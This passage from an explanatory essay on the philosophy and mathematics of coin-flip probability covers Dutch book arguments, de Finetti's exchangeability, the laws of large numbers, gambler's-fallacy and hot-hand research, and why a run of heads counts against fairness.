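The mathematics is sound, but the step from bad prices to bad beliefs has drawn many objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects them. A person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The bookmaker might also buy both of the 0.60 bets instead of selling them, which gives the person who sells them a certain gain of 0.20. Hájek calls this a Czech book, and asks why the chance of a sure gain doesn't count in favour of incoherence. He answers that people should accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. Someone with credences of 0.50 and 0.50 will then sell both bets at 0.60 too, so coherent people can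 also make a sure gain, but only incoherent people accept a sure loss.

Another objection is that the argument about heads and tails assumes that anyone who would buy each bet separately would also buy both together. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but sensibly refuse to make both. Measuring the prizes in utility helps only if utilities add up in the right way.

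The most damaging objection, due to Brian Hedden, is that the argument assumes part of what it is meant to prove. If the person whose credences in heads and tails are both 0.60 pays 0.60 for the bet on heads, they gain 0.40 on heads and lose 0.60 on tails. Weighted by their own credences, the bet is worth 0.40 × 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.60 = −0.12, so they should turn it down. The bet looks fair only to someone who gives tails a weight of 0.40, and so already accepts that the two credences should add up to 1. De Finetti can reply that credences just are prices, but then the theorem is about people's prices, and it remains open whether every belief has one.

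Ramsey seems to have drawn a different lesson. He thought it absurd for a person's choices to depend on how the options are described, as they would for anyone who broke the laws of probability. A bet that pays 1 unit on heads and another that pays 1 unit on tails together guarantee 1 unit, so a person who pays 1.20 for the pair values the same thing at two prices. On this reading, the argument doesn't need a bookmaker, but it still needs a link between belief and choice. Its standard is also too demanding where logic or mathematics settles the answer. The thousandth decimal of pi could not have been different, so strict coherence requires a credence of 0 or 1 that it is a 7, even from someone who can't calculate it. This problem doesn't arise for coin flips, because both results are possible.

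The axioms can also be defended without bets. James Joyce showed in 1998 that, for any measure of inaccuracy that meets certain conditions, someone who breaks the axioms could get closer to the truth by obeying them, however things turn out (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). One such measure is the squared-distance score, where lower is better. Whichever way the coin lands, credences of 0.60 in heads and 0.60 in tails score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while credences of 0.50 and 0.50, which obey the axioms, score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

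### Exchangeable flips

Coherence allows any credence in heads, and it doesn't by itself explain how a subjectivist can learn about a coin. A statistician would usually say that the flips are independent and that their probability of heads, p, is unknown. De Finetti couldn't say this, because he didn't believe the coin had an objective probability of heads. He also couldn't treat the flips as independent in his own credences and still learn from them. Someone who treats them that way and starts with a credence of 1/2 in heads will still have that credence after a thousand heads in a row.

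His substitute was exchangeability. A person's credences about a series of flips are exchangeable if reordering the results never changes the credence. HTHHT then gets the same credence as HHHTT and the eight other orders of three heads and two tails. *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* (Barrett and Chen 2025) shows that this makes the credence in heads the same for every flip. With two flips, the credence in heads on the first is the credence in HH plus the credence in HT, and the credence in heads on the second is the credence in HH plus the credence in TH. These sums are equal because HT and TH get equal credence. But the flips need not be independent, so the result of the first can still change what the person expects of the second.

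De Finetti's representation theorem connects these credences to the standard model. If a person's credences are exchangeable for a series that could go on for ever, then their credence in any particular order of k heads and n − k tails is

∫ p^k(1 − p)^(n − k) dμ(p), taken over p from 0 to 1.

This is a weighted average of models with independent flips, one for each value of p, and μ specifies the weights. If all the weight falls on two values, p₁ and p₂, with weights w₁ and w₂, the integral is w₁p₁^k(1 − p₁)^(n − k) + w₂p₂^k(1 − p₂)^(n − k). Only one set of weights fits a given person's credences. The theorem also implies that the person is certain the relative frequency of heads would approach a limit, and that the weights are their credences about what the limit would be.

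De Finetti used the theorem to argue that objective chance is superfluous. A statistician who spreads their credence over possible values of an unknown chance and a subjectivist who only judges the flips exchangeable can agree on the probability of every sequence and accept all the same bets. The subjectivist may regard p as a device for calculating. This result is valuable because it recovers the usual formulas of statistics without claiming that coins have chances, but it doesn't show that coins lack them. Someone who believes in chance can use the same formula and read the weights as credences about the coin's actual chance of heads. The subjectivist's certainty that the frequency of heads would settle also doesn't guarantee that it would.

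A believer in chance will also ask why anyone should judge the flips exchangeable. Suppose the alternating machine has produced HTHTHT… for a thousand flips. Someone with exchangeable credences considers only the totals, 500 heads and 500 tails, and expects the same of the next flip as they would if the results had come in a jumbled order. To learn the pattern, they would have needed to give alternation some credence beforehand. If they had given it just 1%, and 99% to the coin's being fair, their credence would have been about 0.067 in HTHT and 0.062 in HHTT, so their credences would not have been exchangeable. Barrett and Chen accordingly treat exchangeability as an assumption that people can revise. For cases where each result may depend on the last, they also describe a weaker symmetry, in which credences depend only on how the sequence starts and how often each result follows heads and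 follows tails.

De Finetti could treat the judgement that order doesn't matter as another credence. But people usually make that judgement because they think the coin and the tossing stay the same from flip to flip, and his theorem doesn't explain what makes that belief true when it is true.

### One head and one tail

The condition that the series could go on for ever is essential. Suppose a friend flips a coin twice and tells you that it landed once on each side, but not in which order. You give HT and TH credences of 1/2 each, and HH and TT credences of 0. These credences are exchangeable, because swapping the two results changes nothing. Yet no weighted average of independent flips produces them. To rule out HH, the average must put all its weight on p = 0, since any other value makes two heads possible, but to rule out TT it must put all its weight on p = 1.

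You can't extend these credences to a third flip and keep them exchangeable, because every pair of flips would have to consist of one head and one tail, and at least two of any three flips must match. Also, a head can never make another head less likely in an average of independent flips, but here the first head rules out a second.

The failure becomes negligible in long series. Barrett and Chen report that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1980 that if credences are exchangeable over W flips, then the credences about any k of those flips differ from some weighted average of independent models by at most 4k/W. For ten flips out of 10,000, the error is at most 0.004. For two out of two, the bound is 4, which is no restriction. People who think of a coin's flips as part of a much longer series can therefore use de Finetti's p, at least approximately.

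### The bent coin

Suppose you have a bent coin that you know strongly favours one side, but you don't know which. Its probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, and you give each value a credence of 1/2. Your credence in heads on the first flip is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as for a coin you know to be fair.

Your credences for the coin of unknown bias and a fair coin differ once you consider two flips. Your credence in two heads is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41 for the coin of unknown bias, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin. After you see the first coin land heads once, your credence that its next flip will also land heads is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82.

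| | Coin known to be fair | Bent coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first flip | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two heads | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| A head, then a tail | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Heads, after one head | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Heads, after two heads | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Ten heads in a row | 0.001 | 0.174 |

A bet on two heads is worth up to 0.41 to you with the bent coin, but only 0.25 with the fair one. A psychologist who asked you only about the first flip would find no difference between your beliefs about the two coins, but would find one by also asking how likely you think two heads are.

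Karl Popper thought that subjectivists could not account for this difference. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he imagined a penny for which our initial credence in heads is 1/2. We then get a report on perhaps millions of flips, split almost evenly between heads and tails. Our credence that a future flip will land heads is still 1/2. Popper argued that if probability measures belief in the light of evidence, then this enormous and ideally favourable report is irrelevant. He called this the paradox of ideal evidence.

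A small change to the bent coin example shows how the report affects your credences. Suppose p is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, and your credence in each is 1/3. Your credence in heads on the first flip is then 0.5, in two heads about 0.36, and in heads after one head about 0.71. If you now see twenty flips, ten of them heads, Bayes' theorem raises your credence that p is 0.5 from 1/3 to more than 99.99%. The evidence is irrelevant to whether the next flip lands heads, since your credence in that is still 0.5, but it is highly relevant to whether the next two flips both land heads, since your credence in that falls to 0.25. Seeing one more head would now hardly change your credence in heads on the following flip.

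Brian Skyrms studied this property in 1977 and 1980 under the name "resiliency". A credence is resilient if it changes little when a person learns a wide range of other things. For the untested coin, the credence of 1/2 rises to 0.71 after one head, while for the tested coin it barely changes. Even a resilient credence should change once a person sees how the coin has landed.

A subjectivist can explain what Lisa, the speaker in Bostrom's example, means when she insists that the situation itself makes the probability of heads 50%. She has a credence of 1/2 in heads on each flip and expects to keep it whatever the other flips show. In de Finetti's formula, she puts all or nearly all of her weight on p = 1/2. "Nearly all" is the safer reading, because if she put all her weight there, she could never find out that she was wrong.

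Popper was right that one number can't express both what a person expects and how much evidence they have, but subjectivists never had to use only one number. Some philosophers still think that a person who knows nothing about a coin shouldn't have a precise credence even for the first flip. Such a person might buy a bet on heads only below 0.20 and sell it only above 0.80, and regard no single price in between as fair. De Finetti's definition requires a single fair price, so it rules out this kind of caution.

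### Are coherent credences arbitrary?

Subjectivists in de Finetti's tradition ask only that people obey the probability axioms and update their credences by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. Someone could therefore examine an ordinary coin, put nearly all their credence on p = 0.9, and still be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this permits states of mind "that we would normally call crazy", and that an extreme subjectivist has nothing that does for credences what truth does for ordinary beliefs.

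One response is to add requirements. Some subjectivists insist on giving every possibility a credence above 0, which rules out being so sure that p = 0.9 that no flips could change one's mind. But this still permits a credence of 0.999 that p = 0.9, so it hardly answers the charge. Others want credences to match known frequencies or, if chances exist, known chances, a norm that Lewis called the Principal Principle. Objective Bayesians hold that evidence largely determines what a rational person believes, and the most extreme hold that it leaves exactly one permissible credence. Jon Williamson's more moderate version, from 2010, requires credences to match the evidence and, where the evidence doesn't settle them, to be spread as evenly as possible over the basic outcomes.

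The old principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no known reason to favour one, so it gives heads a probability of 1/2. The physicist E. T. Jaynes defended a more general rule, which selects the probabilities with the greatest entropy among all those that fit what is known. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. For a single flip with credence h in heads, it is −h log h − (1 − h) log(1 − h). With logarithms to base 2, this is 1 when h is 0.5 and about 0.47 when h is 0.9.

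Spreading credence evenly can give conflicting answers, depending on which quantity we spread it over. In a well-known example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot. The answer is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over lengths, 1/4 if over the areas of the faces, and 1/8 if over volumes. The same problem arises with coins. If we know nothing about p, the coin's probability of heads, we may spread credence evenly over its values, which gives a credence of 1/2 that p is at most 1/2. But we also know nothing about p², the probability of two heads in two flips. If we spread credence evenly over p² instead, the credence that p is at most 1/2 drops to 1/4, and the credence in heads on the first flip rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

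Jaynes proposed that we should assign the same probabilities whenever we have the same knowledge. If we know nothing that distinguishes heads from tails, swapping their names should not change our credences. This rules out an even spread over p², which gives heads a credence of 2/3. However, many ways of weighting p satisfy this symmetry. We can put all the weight on 1/2, put half on 0.9 and half on 0.1, or spread it evenly from 0 to 1. Each gives heads a credence of 1/2 on the first flip, but they give two heads in a row credences of 0.25, 0.41 and 1/3 respectively, so symmetry doesn't determine how we should update after the first flip.

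Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to make probability a branch of logic, ran into this problem with examples that amount to three flips. One can treat the eight possible sequences as equally probable, but then a head on the first flip leaves the probability of another at 1/2, and nobody ever learns anything. Carnap preferred to give equal probabilities to the four possible numbers of heads, and then divide each share among the orders. HHH gets 1/4, each order with two heads gets 1/12, and after one head the probability of another is 2/3. He admired this method for being simple and natural, but later accepted a whole family of rules. After k heads in n flips, they give the next head a probability of

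(k + λ/2)/(n + λ),

where a larger λ means slower learning. With λ = 2, one head raises the probability of another to 2/3, and with λ = 100 only to about 0.505. Logic doesn't say which λ to use.

Permissive subjectivists take such results as support. Ramsey said he could not perceive the logical relations that the economist John Maynard Keynes thought existed between evidence and belief. He suspected that nobody else could either, since people agree so little about them. He observed that everyone gives heads a probability of 1/2, but no one can say exactly what evidence that probability is relative to. Gillies argues that if there is no uniquely rational starting point, the cubes are no longer a paradox, because one person can spread their credence over lengths and another over areas without contradiction. People's credences also tend to converge as they see the same flips, so long as nobody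 has ruled out the truth in advance.

Permissive subjectivists also don't have to treat all coherent opinions as equally good. Ramsey thought that we should judge people's habits of forming beliefs. For someone who judges by colour whether toadstools are poisonous, the best credence that a yellow one is poisonous is roughly the proportion of yellow ones that are. De Finetti came to prefer scoring forecasts to betting on them, and we can use scores to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. If half the flips land heads, someone who gives heads a probability of 0.8 on every flip will average 0.34 on the squared-distance score, where lower is better, while someone who gives it 0.5 will average 0.25.

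The dispute matters less in practice for ordinary coins than it might seem, because nearly everyone has seen coins flipped, heard about other coins, and learned a little physics. A permissive subjectivist with this background will be about as confident that p is 1/2 as an objective Bayesian. They disagree about someone who has the same background but still starts out nearly certain that p is 0.9. The objective Bayesian says this person has misjudged the evidence. The permissive subjectivist can predict that the person will lose money and score badly, but that prediction is only one of the subjectivist's own credences.

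## What a fair coin's probability says about its flips

People who disagree about what probability is can still agree on what follows from the standard model of a fair coin, including how probable any finite sequence of flips is and how the relative frequency of heads will probably behave as the flips go on.

### Close to half

A fair coin produces any given sequence of n flips with probability 2^−n, because each flip contributes a factor of 1/2. Ten heads in a row and HTHHTTHTTH both have probability 1/1,024. Shen (2009) points out in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* that a series of 1,000 flips has 2^1000 possible outcomes, all equally probable. Each has a probability above zero, so a fair coin can produce any of them. A long run of heads is as probable as any other sequence of the same length, so a lower probability can't be the reason people take it as evidence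 of bias.

Some totals are more probable than others because more sequences produce them. Only one sequence of ten flips has ten heads, while 252 have five, so the probability of exactly five heads is 252/1,024, or 0.246. Equal numbers of heads and tails become less likely as the number of flips grows. The probability is 0.080 for 100 flips and about 0.0008 for a million, and for large n it is close to √(2/(πn)). Half heads is still the most probable total, but the probability is spread over more totals near it.

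To find how far the number of heads in n flips usually is from half, let D be the number of heads minus n/2. Each flip moves D up or down by 1/2 with equal probability, whatever the value of D. The squares of D + 1/2 and D − 1/2 average D² + 1/4, so each flip adds 1/4 to the average value of D². After n flips that average is n/4, and its square root, √n/2, is the standard deviation, the typical gap between the number of heads and n/2. In a long series, the number of heads falls within one standard deviation of n/2 about 68% of the time and within two about 95% of the time.

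In n flips of a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from n/2 by about √n/2, so the proportion of heads typically differs from 1/2 by about 1/(2√n). With a hundred times as many flips, the typical gap in the number of heads is ten times larger, and the typical gap in the proportion is ten times smaller.

| Flips | Probability of exactly half heads | Typical gap from half, in heads | Typical gap in the proportion | Probability of a proportion within 0.01 of 1/2 |
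|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.246 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.236 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.956 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 500 | 0.0005 | almost 1 |

"It evens out in the long run" is true of the proportion and false of the number of heads.

### The weak and strong laws of large numbers

The last column of the table illustrates the weak law of large numbers. According to this law, the probability that the proportion of heads after n flips lies within any fixed margin of 1/2, however small, approaches 1 as n grows.

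The proof needs only the average squared gap between the proportion of heads and 1/2, which is 1/(4n) for n flips. Suppose the proportion misses 1/2 by more than ε with probability q. Those misses alone contribute at least qε² to the average, so q can't be more than 1/(4nε²). For a million flips and a margin of 0.01, q is at most 1/400. The true probability is far smaller, but the bound is enough for the proof because it shrinks to zero as n grows.

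The weak law deals with one number of flips at a time, so it leaves open whether the proportion of heads in a single continuing sequence stays near 1/2. For example, if a lamp flashes on day n with probability 1/n, independently of the other days, the daily probability of a flash shrinks towards zero. Yet because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the lamp flashes infinitely often with probability 1. If the proportion of heads strayed outside the margin as often as this lamp flashes, the weak law would still hold, but the proportion would never stay within the margin permanently.

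The strong law closes this gap. Under this law, the proportion of heads in an infinite sequence of fair flips converges to 1/2 with probability 1. The proof works because large misses become rare much faster than the lamp's flashes do. After n flips, the probability that the proportion differs from 1/2 by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), and these bounds have a finite sum over all n. For ε = 0.01, the bounds from n = 100,000 onwards add up to about 0.00002. So the probability that a fair coin's proportion of heads is more than 0.01 away from 1/2 at flip 100,000 or any later flip is less than 1 in 40,000.

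Even the strong law doesn't give a number of flips by which every sequence has settled, since whatever number we choose, some sequences take longer. Both laws also assume that the flips are independent and that p stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against propensity theorists who use the laws to show that a coin's tendency must appear as a frequency. They have to assume that a real coin and tosser meet these conditions, because nobody can prove it.

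### Probability 1 is not necessity

Hájek argued against frequentism that a fair coin could land heads forever, which is consistent with the strong law of large numbers. The probability of heads on the first n flips is 2^−n, which approaches zero as n grows. Heads on every flip can't be more probable than that for any n, so its probability must be zero. The same reasoning applies to every other infinite sequence, including whichever one the coin would actually produce, so a sequence with probability zero isn't necessarily impossible.

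"With probability 1" means only that the exceptions together have probability zero. There are as many exceptions to the strong law as there are infinite sequences of flips. Inserting two heads after each flip of any infinite sequence produces a sequence in which at least two thirds of the results are heads, which is an exception, and different starting sequences give different exceptions. All the exceptions are possible unless, as a few philosophers have proposed, some law of nature rules them out.

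Some philosophers would prefer to give every possible sequence a positive probability. This requires infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, which Kolmogorov's theory does not allow. Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals wouldn't help. He compares heads on every flip with heads on every flip from the second onwards. Each is an unbroken run of heads in an endless series of independent fair flips, so they should have the same probability, x. But heads on every flip also requires heads on the first flip, which halves the probability. So x = x/2, and x is zero. A defender of infinitesimals has to say that the two runs differ in probability because one contains an extra flip, even though nothing else distinguishes them.

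The distinction between improbable and impossible also matters in physics. In *Randomness?*, Landsman (2019) considers series of quantum measurements whose results are not algorithmically random. Such series have low or even zero probability but remain possible. Landsman concludes that physicists should treat the ban on signalling faster than light as a statistical law, like the second law of thermodynamics, rather than an absolute one.

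A finite record of flips cannot rule out any limiting frequency of heads, an objection Hájek also raised against the frequentists. However many flips are recorded, their share of the total shrinks to zero as the flips continue, so the limit depends entirely on the later flips. Anyone who treats the recorded flips as a guide to the rest has to assume that a misleading record is improbable.

### Why the laws can't define probability

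The strong law can't serve as a definition of probability because it already relies on the concept. Under the law, the relative frequency of heads settles at p with probability 1, so anyone who defines p as the value at which the frequency settles must already understand what "probability 1" means.

Shen finds the same circularity in finite series. A fair coin can land tails on more or less than half its flips, but a large departure from half is "highly improbable", and that phrase also needs an interpretation. A frequentist who interprets it as another frequency faces the same regress as in Pruss's endless series of endless sequences. Suppose the 0.956 in the table means that about 956 of every 1,000 series of 10,000 flips end within 0.01 of half. That count will also vary from one set of 1,000 series to the next, typically by six or seven, and it could in principle be zero.

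Shen's solution is a version of Cournot's principle, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. In its simplest form, the principle is that events with very small probabilities do not happen. The French mathematician Émile Borel defended it as a practical rule. Parisians read in the newspapers every day about a strange accident that had happened to one of them, and life would be impossible for anyone who feared all such accidents. Since Paris had nearly a million inhabitants, Borel concluded that in practice one can ignore probabilities below one in a million. Shen prefers a comparative rule, that people should give less consideration to an event that is much less probable than another with equally grave consequences. In a million flips of a fair coin, the number of tails is so unlikely to differ from 500,000 by more than 100,000 that someone who believes the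 coin is fair can ignore the possibility. If it happened anyway, that person should stop believing the coin is fair.

This removes the circularity, but it gives up the idea that probability is nothing more than frequency. Small probabilities now get their meaning from advice about what to disregard, which a subjectivist could accept. The principle is also false if stated without qualification, because a million flips must produce some sequence, and each sequence has probability 2^−1,000,000.

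Believers in chance and subjectivists can use the laws of large numbers without circularity, because their concepts of probability don't come from those laws. For believers in chance, the laws connect the chance of heads on each flip with the chance that a long series will be nearly balanced. For subjectivists, the laws connect credences. Anyone who is certain that the standard model holds with p = 1/2 must, to be coherent, be almost certain that close to half of a million flips will be heads.

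### Ten heads, then a million flips

Suppose a fair coin lands heads on its first ten flips. The proportion of heads can still approach 1/2 without tails coming up more often than heads in later flips. We should expect five heads in the next ten flips, which makes 15 heads in 20 flips, a proportion of 0.75. After 90 flips beyond the first ten, the expected proportion is 0.55. After 990 it is 0.505, and after a million it is about 0.500005. The expected surplus of heads over tails remains ten throughout, but it becomes a smaller share of the total number of flips.

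The actual surplus will probably be far from ten by then. Over a million flips it typically changes by about 1,000 in either direction, so the original ten heads hardly matter.

A fair coin's surplus of heads over tails will return to zero at some point with probability 1, but this doesn't mean that tails are due. From a surplus of ten, it is equally likely to reach twenty or zero first. With probability 1, the surplus will also reach 1,000 and every other whole number at some point, and the average wait for its return to zero is infinite.

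### What gamblers expect

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Laplace noticed it among players of the French lottery, who rushed to bet on numbers that had not come up for a long time. He also described the opposite illusion, which led players to bet on the numbers that had come up most often. He rejected both, writing that "the past ought to have no influence upon the future".

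Laplace's maxim holds for a coin we know to be fair. If we don't know the coin's bias, ten heads are a reason to expect more heads, as with the bent coin. They are not a reason to expect tails in either case, so the gambler's fallacy is still a mistake when we are uncertain about the coin.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced the mistake to a belief in a "law of small numbers", according to which even a small sample should closely resemble the population it comes from. People who believe this expect ten flips to look as balanced as ten thousand. Trained researchers make a similar mistake. *Belief in the law of small numbers* (Tversky and Kahneman 1982, reprinted from 1971) describes a survey of people at two meetings of psychologists. They were told that an experiment on 20 subjects had produced a statistically significant result, one that would be unlikely if there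 were no real effect. They then estimated the probability that a new group of 10 subjects, tested separately, would also give a significant result. The median answer was 0.85. If the true effect is as large as the first experiment suggested, the correct figure is a little under one half, because a smaller group gives a noisier result.

In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) paid participants for accurate judgements about coin flips. The participants overestimated how likely short sequences were to be balanced between heads and tails, but underestimated how likely large samples were to come close to the true proportion. They seem to have thought sample size matters much less than it does.

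Real gamblers' bets give a better idea of how much money people stake on these beliefs. In *Predicting Lotto Numbers*, Suetens, Galbo-Jørgensen and Tyran (2015) studied the Danish state lottery, which draws 7 balls from an urn of 36 on live television every Saturday. One week's draw has no influence on the next. The economists obtained records of 25,807 people who played online over 28 weeks in 2005. These people played a form of the game in which players pick 8 to 31 numbers and the lottery combines them into tickets. Danish law requires online players to identify themselves, so the economists could follow each person's choices from week to week.

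On average, players placed about 2% fewer bets on numbers that had come up the week before than on numbers that had not, as the gambler's fallacy predicts. But when a number had come up repeatedly, players bet about 1% more on it for each additional recent week in which it had won. Among the players who reacted clearly to past draws, 55% both avoided last week's numbers and favored numbers on a streak, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random.

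Suetens and colleagues explain this with a theory by the economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos. Someone who expects small samples to be balanced will at first bet against a repeat. If the number keeps repeating, the streak looks too long to be random, so they begin to suspect that the number is special and bet on it. The effects are small, partly because many players choose the same numbers every week. The players were also unusual, as 82% were men and they bought about twice as many tickets as other online players. Still, the lottery is a cleaner test than sport or the stock market, where a streak may have a real cause.

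*Baccarat gamblers follow trends rather than adhere to the gambler's fallacy* (*Acta Psychologica*, 2025) analyzed almost 18 million games of baccarat played by 6,625 customers of one casino. Most of these gamblers bet that a streak would continue, the opposite of the gambler's fallacy, and did so more often the longer it grew. The tendency weakened when a streak was interrupted. Whether people bet with streaks or against them seems to depend on the game, but both kinds of bettor treat past results as a guide to an unpredictable next one.

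### The flips that follow a head

Suppose you flip a fair coin a fixed number of times and work out what proportion of the flips right after a head are also heads. The economists Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that the expected proportion is less than 1/2, so comparing it with 1/2 is not a reliable way to check whether a head makes another head less likely. Three flips are enough to show this.

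| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Proportion of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

All eight sequences of three flips are equally probable, and six of them contain at least one flip that follows a head. The proportion of those flips that are heads, averaged over the six sequences, is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12, or about 0.417.

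Earlier flips still don't affect later ones. If we pool all the flips that follow a head, four of the eight are heads, as independence requires. The average is lower because it gives each sequence the same weight, however many flips it contributes. HHH contributes two heads to the pool and HTT contributes one tail, but they count equally in the average.

Miller and Sanjurjo's proof shows the cause. Suppose someone flips the coin three times, picks at random one of the flips that follow a head, and tells us that it was the second. The first flip must have been heads. If the second was tails, it is the only flip that follows a head, so the person was certain to pick it. If it was heads, the third flip also follows a head, so the person had a 1/2 probability of picking the second. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the second flip was heads is (1/2 × 1/2)/(1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3. If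 the person picked the third flip, the probability that it was heads is 1/2, because its result doesn't affect which flips follow a head. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall probability that the picked flip was heads is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, which is 5/12.

It matters that the person chose the flip after seeing the whole sequence. A gambler who bets on heads right after each head, while the coin is still being flipped, wins half the bets on average. Miller and Sanjurjo describe a lottery ticket that exploits this difference. Someone flips a fair coin four times and records each flip that follows a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half the recorded flips are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If there is a tie or nothing to record, the four flips are repeated. The ticket is worth $4 because six sequences lose and only four win, although $5 looks like a fair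 price.

The bias shrinks as sequences get longer, but it shrinks slowly for flips that follow a streak. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected proportion of heads among flips that follow five heads in a row is only 0.35. The computer scientist Gusfield (2015) wrote *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips* to correct errors in the *New York Times*'s account of this calculation.

Miller and Sanjurjo's result reversed the conclusion drawn from a famous study of streaks. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky examined the "hot hand", the belief that basketball players are more likely to score after a run of successes. In their controlled experiment, 26 players from Cornell University each took up to 100 shots from a distance where they were expected to score about half the time. On average they scored on 49% of shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses.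 The difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and the researchers called belief in the hot hand "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

They had compared the difference with zero, which was the wrong benchmark. A steady player who takes 100 shots and makes each with probability 1/2 should appear to do about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses, for the same reason that the three flips gave 5/12. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for each player's number of shots and success rate, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. Of the 25 players who had both kinds of streak, 19 did better after hits. For comparison, the gap between the best and the median three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points.

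They also ran a test that avoids the bias. If a player's probability of scoring never changes, every order of the same hits and misses is equally probable, which is de Finetti's exchangeability. They compared each player's record with its reorderings, and the results agreed with the corrected ones. A later experiment with Olympic players had found a difference of −2 points. Each player had taken only 40 shots, for which the expected difference with no hot hand is −20 points, so the corrected result is a hot hand of about 18 points.

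These findings concern basketball players, whose skill and concentration can vary from one shot to the next, and they don't support a gambler's belief that a fair coin is due to land tails. Miller and Sanjurjo suggest that the bias may help the gambler's fallacy persist. Suppose someone watches many short series of flips and remembers the proportion of heads among the flips that followed heads in each series, but not how many flips that proportion was based on. The proportions they remember will average less than half.

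## Why a streak counts against fairness when all sequences are equally probable

If a coin is fair, 100 heads in a row have a probability of 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31, the same as any particular irregular sequence of 100 flips. Yet people who saw the 100 heads would stop believing that the coin was fair, while people who saw the irregular sequence would not. In *Randomness*, Vitányi (2001) imagines an argument in which we protest that a coin that has landed heads a hundred times cannot be fair, and its owner answers that all sequences are equally probable and one of them had to come up.

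The owner's arithmetic is correct. In the 1760s, however, the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert thought that the low probability of 100 heads was enough to justify the protest. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) reports that he held a run of a hundred to be physically impossible, and that it had never happened and never would. But any irregular sequence that someone writes down beforehand is just as unlikely to turn up. If eight billion people each completed 100 flips every minute, a given sequence would turn up about once in 300 trillion years. And anyone who rejected fairness whenever they saw a sequence with a probability of 2^−100 would have to reject it after every 100 flips.

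### Rival explanations

A hundred heads in a row are suspicious because another hypothesis makes them far more probable. A two-headed coin produces them with probability 1, which is about 10^30 (exactly 2^100) times their probability with a fair coin. There is no such alternative hypothesis for an irregular sequence with 53 heads. A two-headed coin can't produce it, and even the best-fitting biased coin, which lands heads with probability 0.53, makes it only 1.2 times as probable as a fair coin does.

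The general rule behind this comparison is the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo credits to Ian Hacking in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019). Data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

The law of likelihood doesn't solve the puzzle by itself. Once we have seen the irregular sequence, we can describe a machine built to produce exactly that sequence, and the law also favors this hypothesis over a fair coin by a factor of 2^100. The statistician Richard Royall accepted a similar result for cards. If the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of diamonds, the law favors the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds over the hypothesis that the deck is normal, by a factor of 52. The same is true for any other card and a deck made up entirely of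 that card. In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), Mayo rejects the appeal to prior beliefs as a way out and concludes that the law fails as an account of evidence.

But prior beliefs do explain why nobody should believe in the machine. There are 2^100 such machines, one for each sequence, and your credences in them can't add up to more than 1. Suppose you have a credence of 0.001 that somebody has rigged the flips to produce one particular sequence, but no idea which. Your credence in each machine is then 0.001 × 2^−100. When a sequence appears, it rules out every machine except the one that produces it, and favours that machine over the fair coin by a factor of 2^100. This factor cancels the 2^−100, so your credence that somebody rigged the flips is still 0.001.

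The credence given to the two-headed coin doesn't have to be divided among 2^100 similar hypotheses. People make such coins, and if the initial credence that this is one of them were only one in a billion, 100 heads would still make it overwhelmingly more credible than a fair coin. Mayo is right that the likelihoods alone don't distinguish the two-headed coin from the machine, so this answer requires giving hypotheses prior probabilities, which Neyman was unwilling to do.

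Laplace had already explained suspicious arrangements by their likely causes, in a passage that Vitányi quotes. If we see letters on a table that spell "Constantinople", we judge that they did not fall that way by chance. Laplace's reason was that people use this word, which makes it far more probable that somebody arranged the letters. The arrangement is not "less possible than others", and we would suspect nothing if no language used the word.

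Suppose we draw fourteen letters at random from an alphabet of 26. The chance that they spell "Constantinople" is about 1 in 6 × 10^19, the same as for any other sequence of fourteen letters. Someone who instead picks a word at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 and lays out its letters has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing "Constantinople", but will never produce a meaningless jumble. The letters are therefore evidence of a cause only to someone who knows that the word exists. Similarly, a sequence of flips that looks irregular to most people could be suspicious to someone who recognises a name in Morse code.

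### Features chosen in advance

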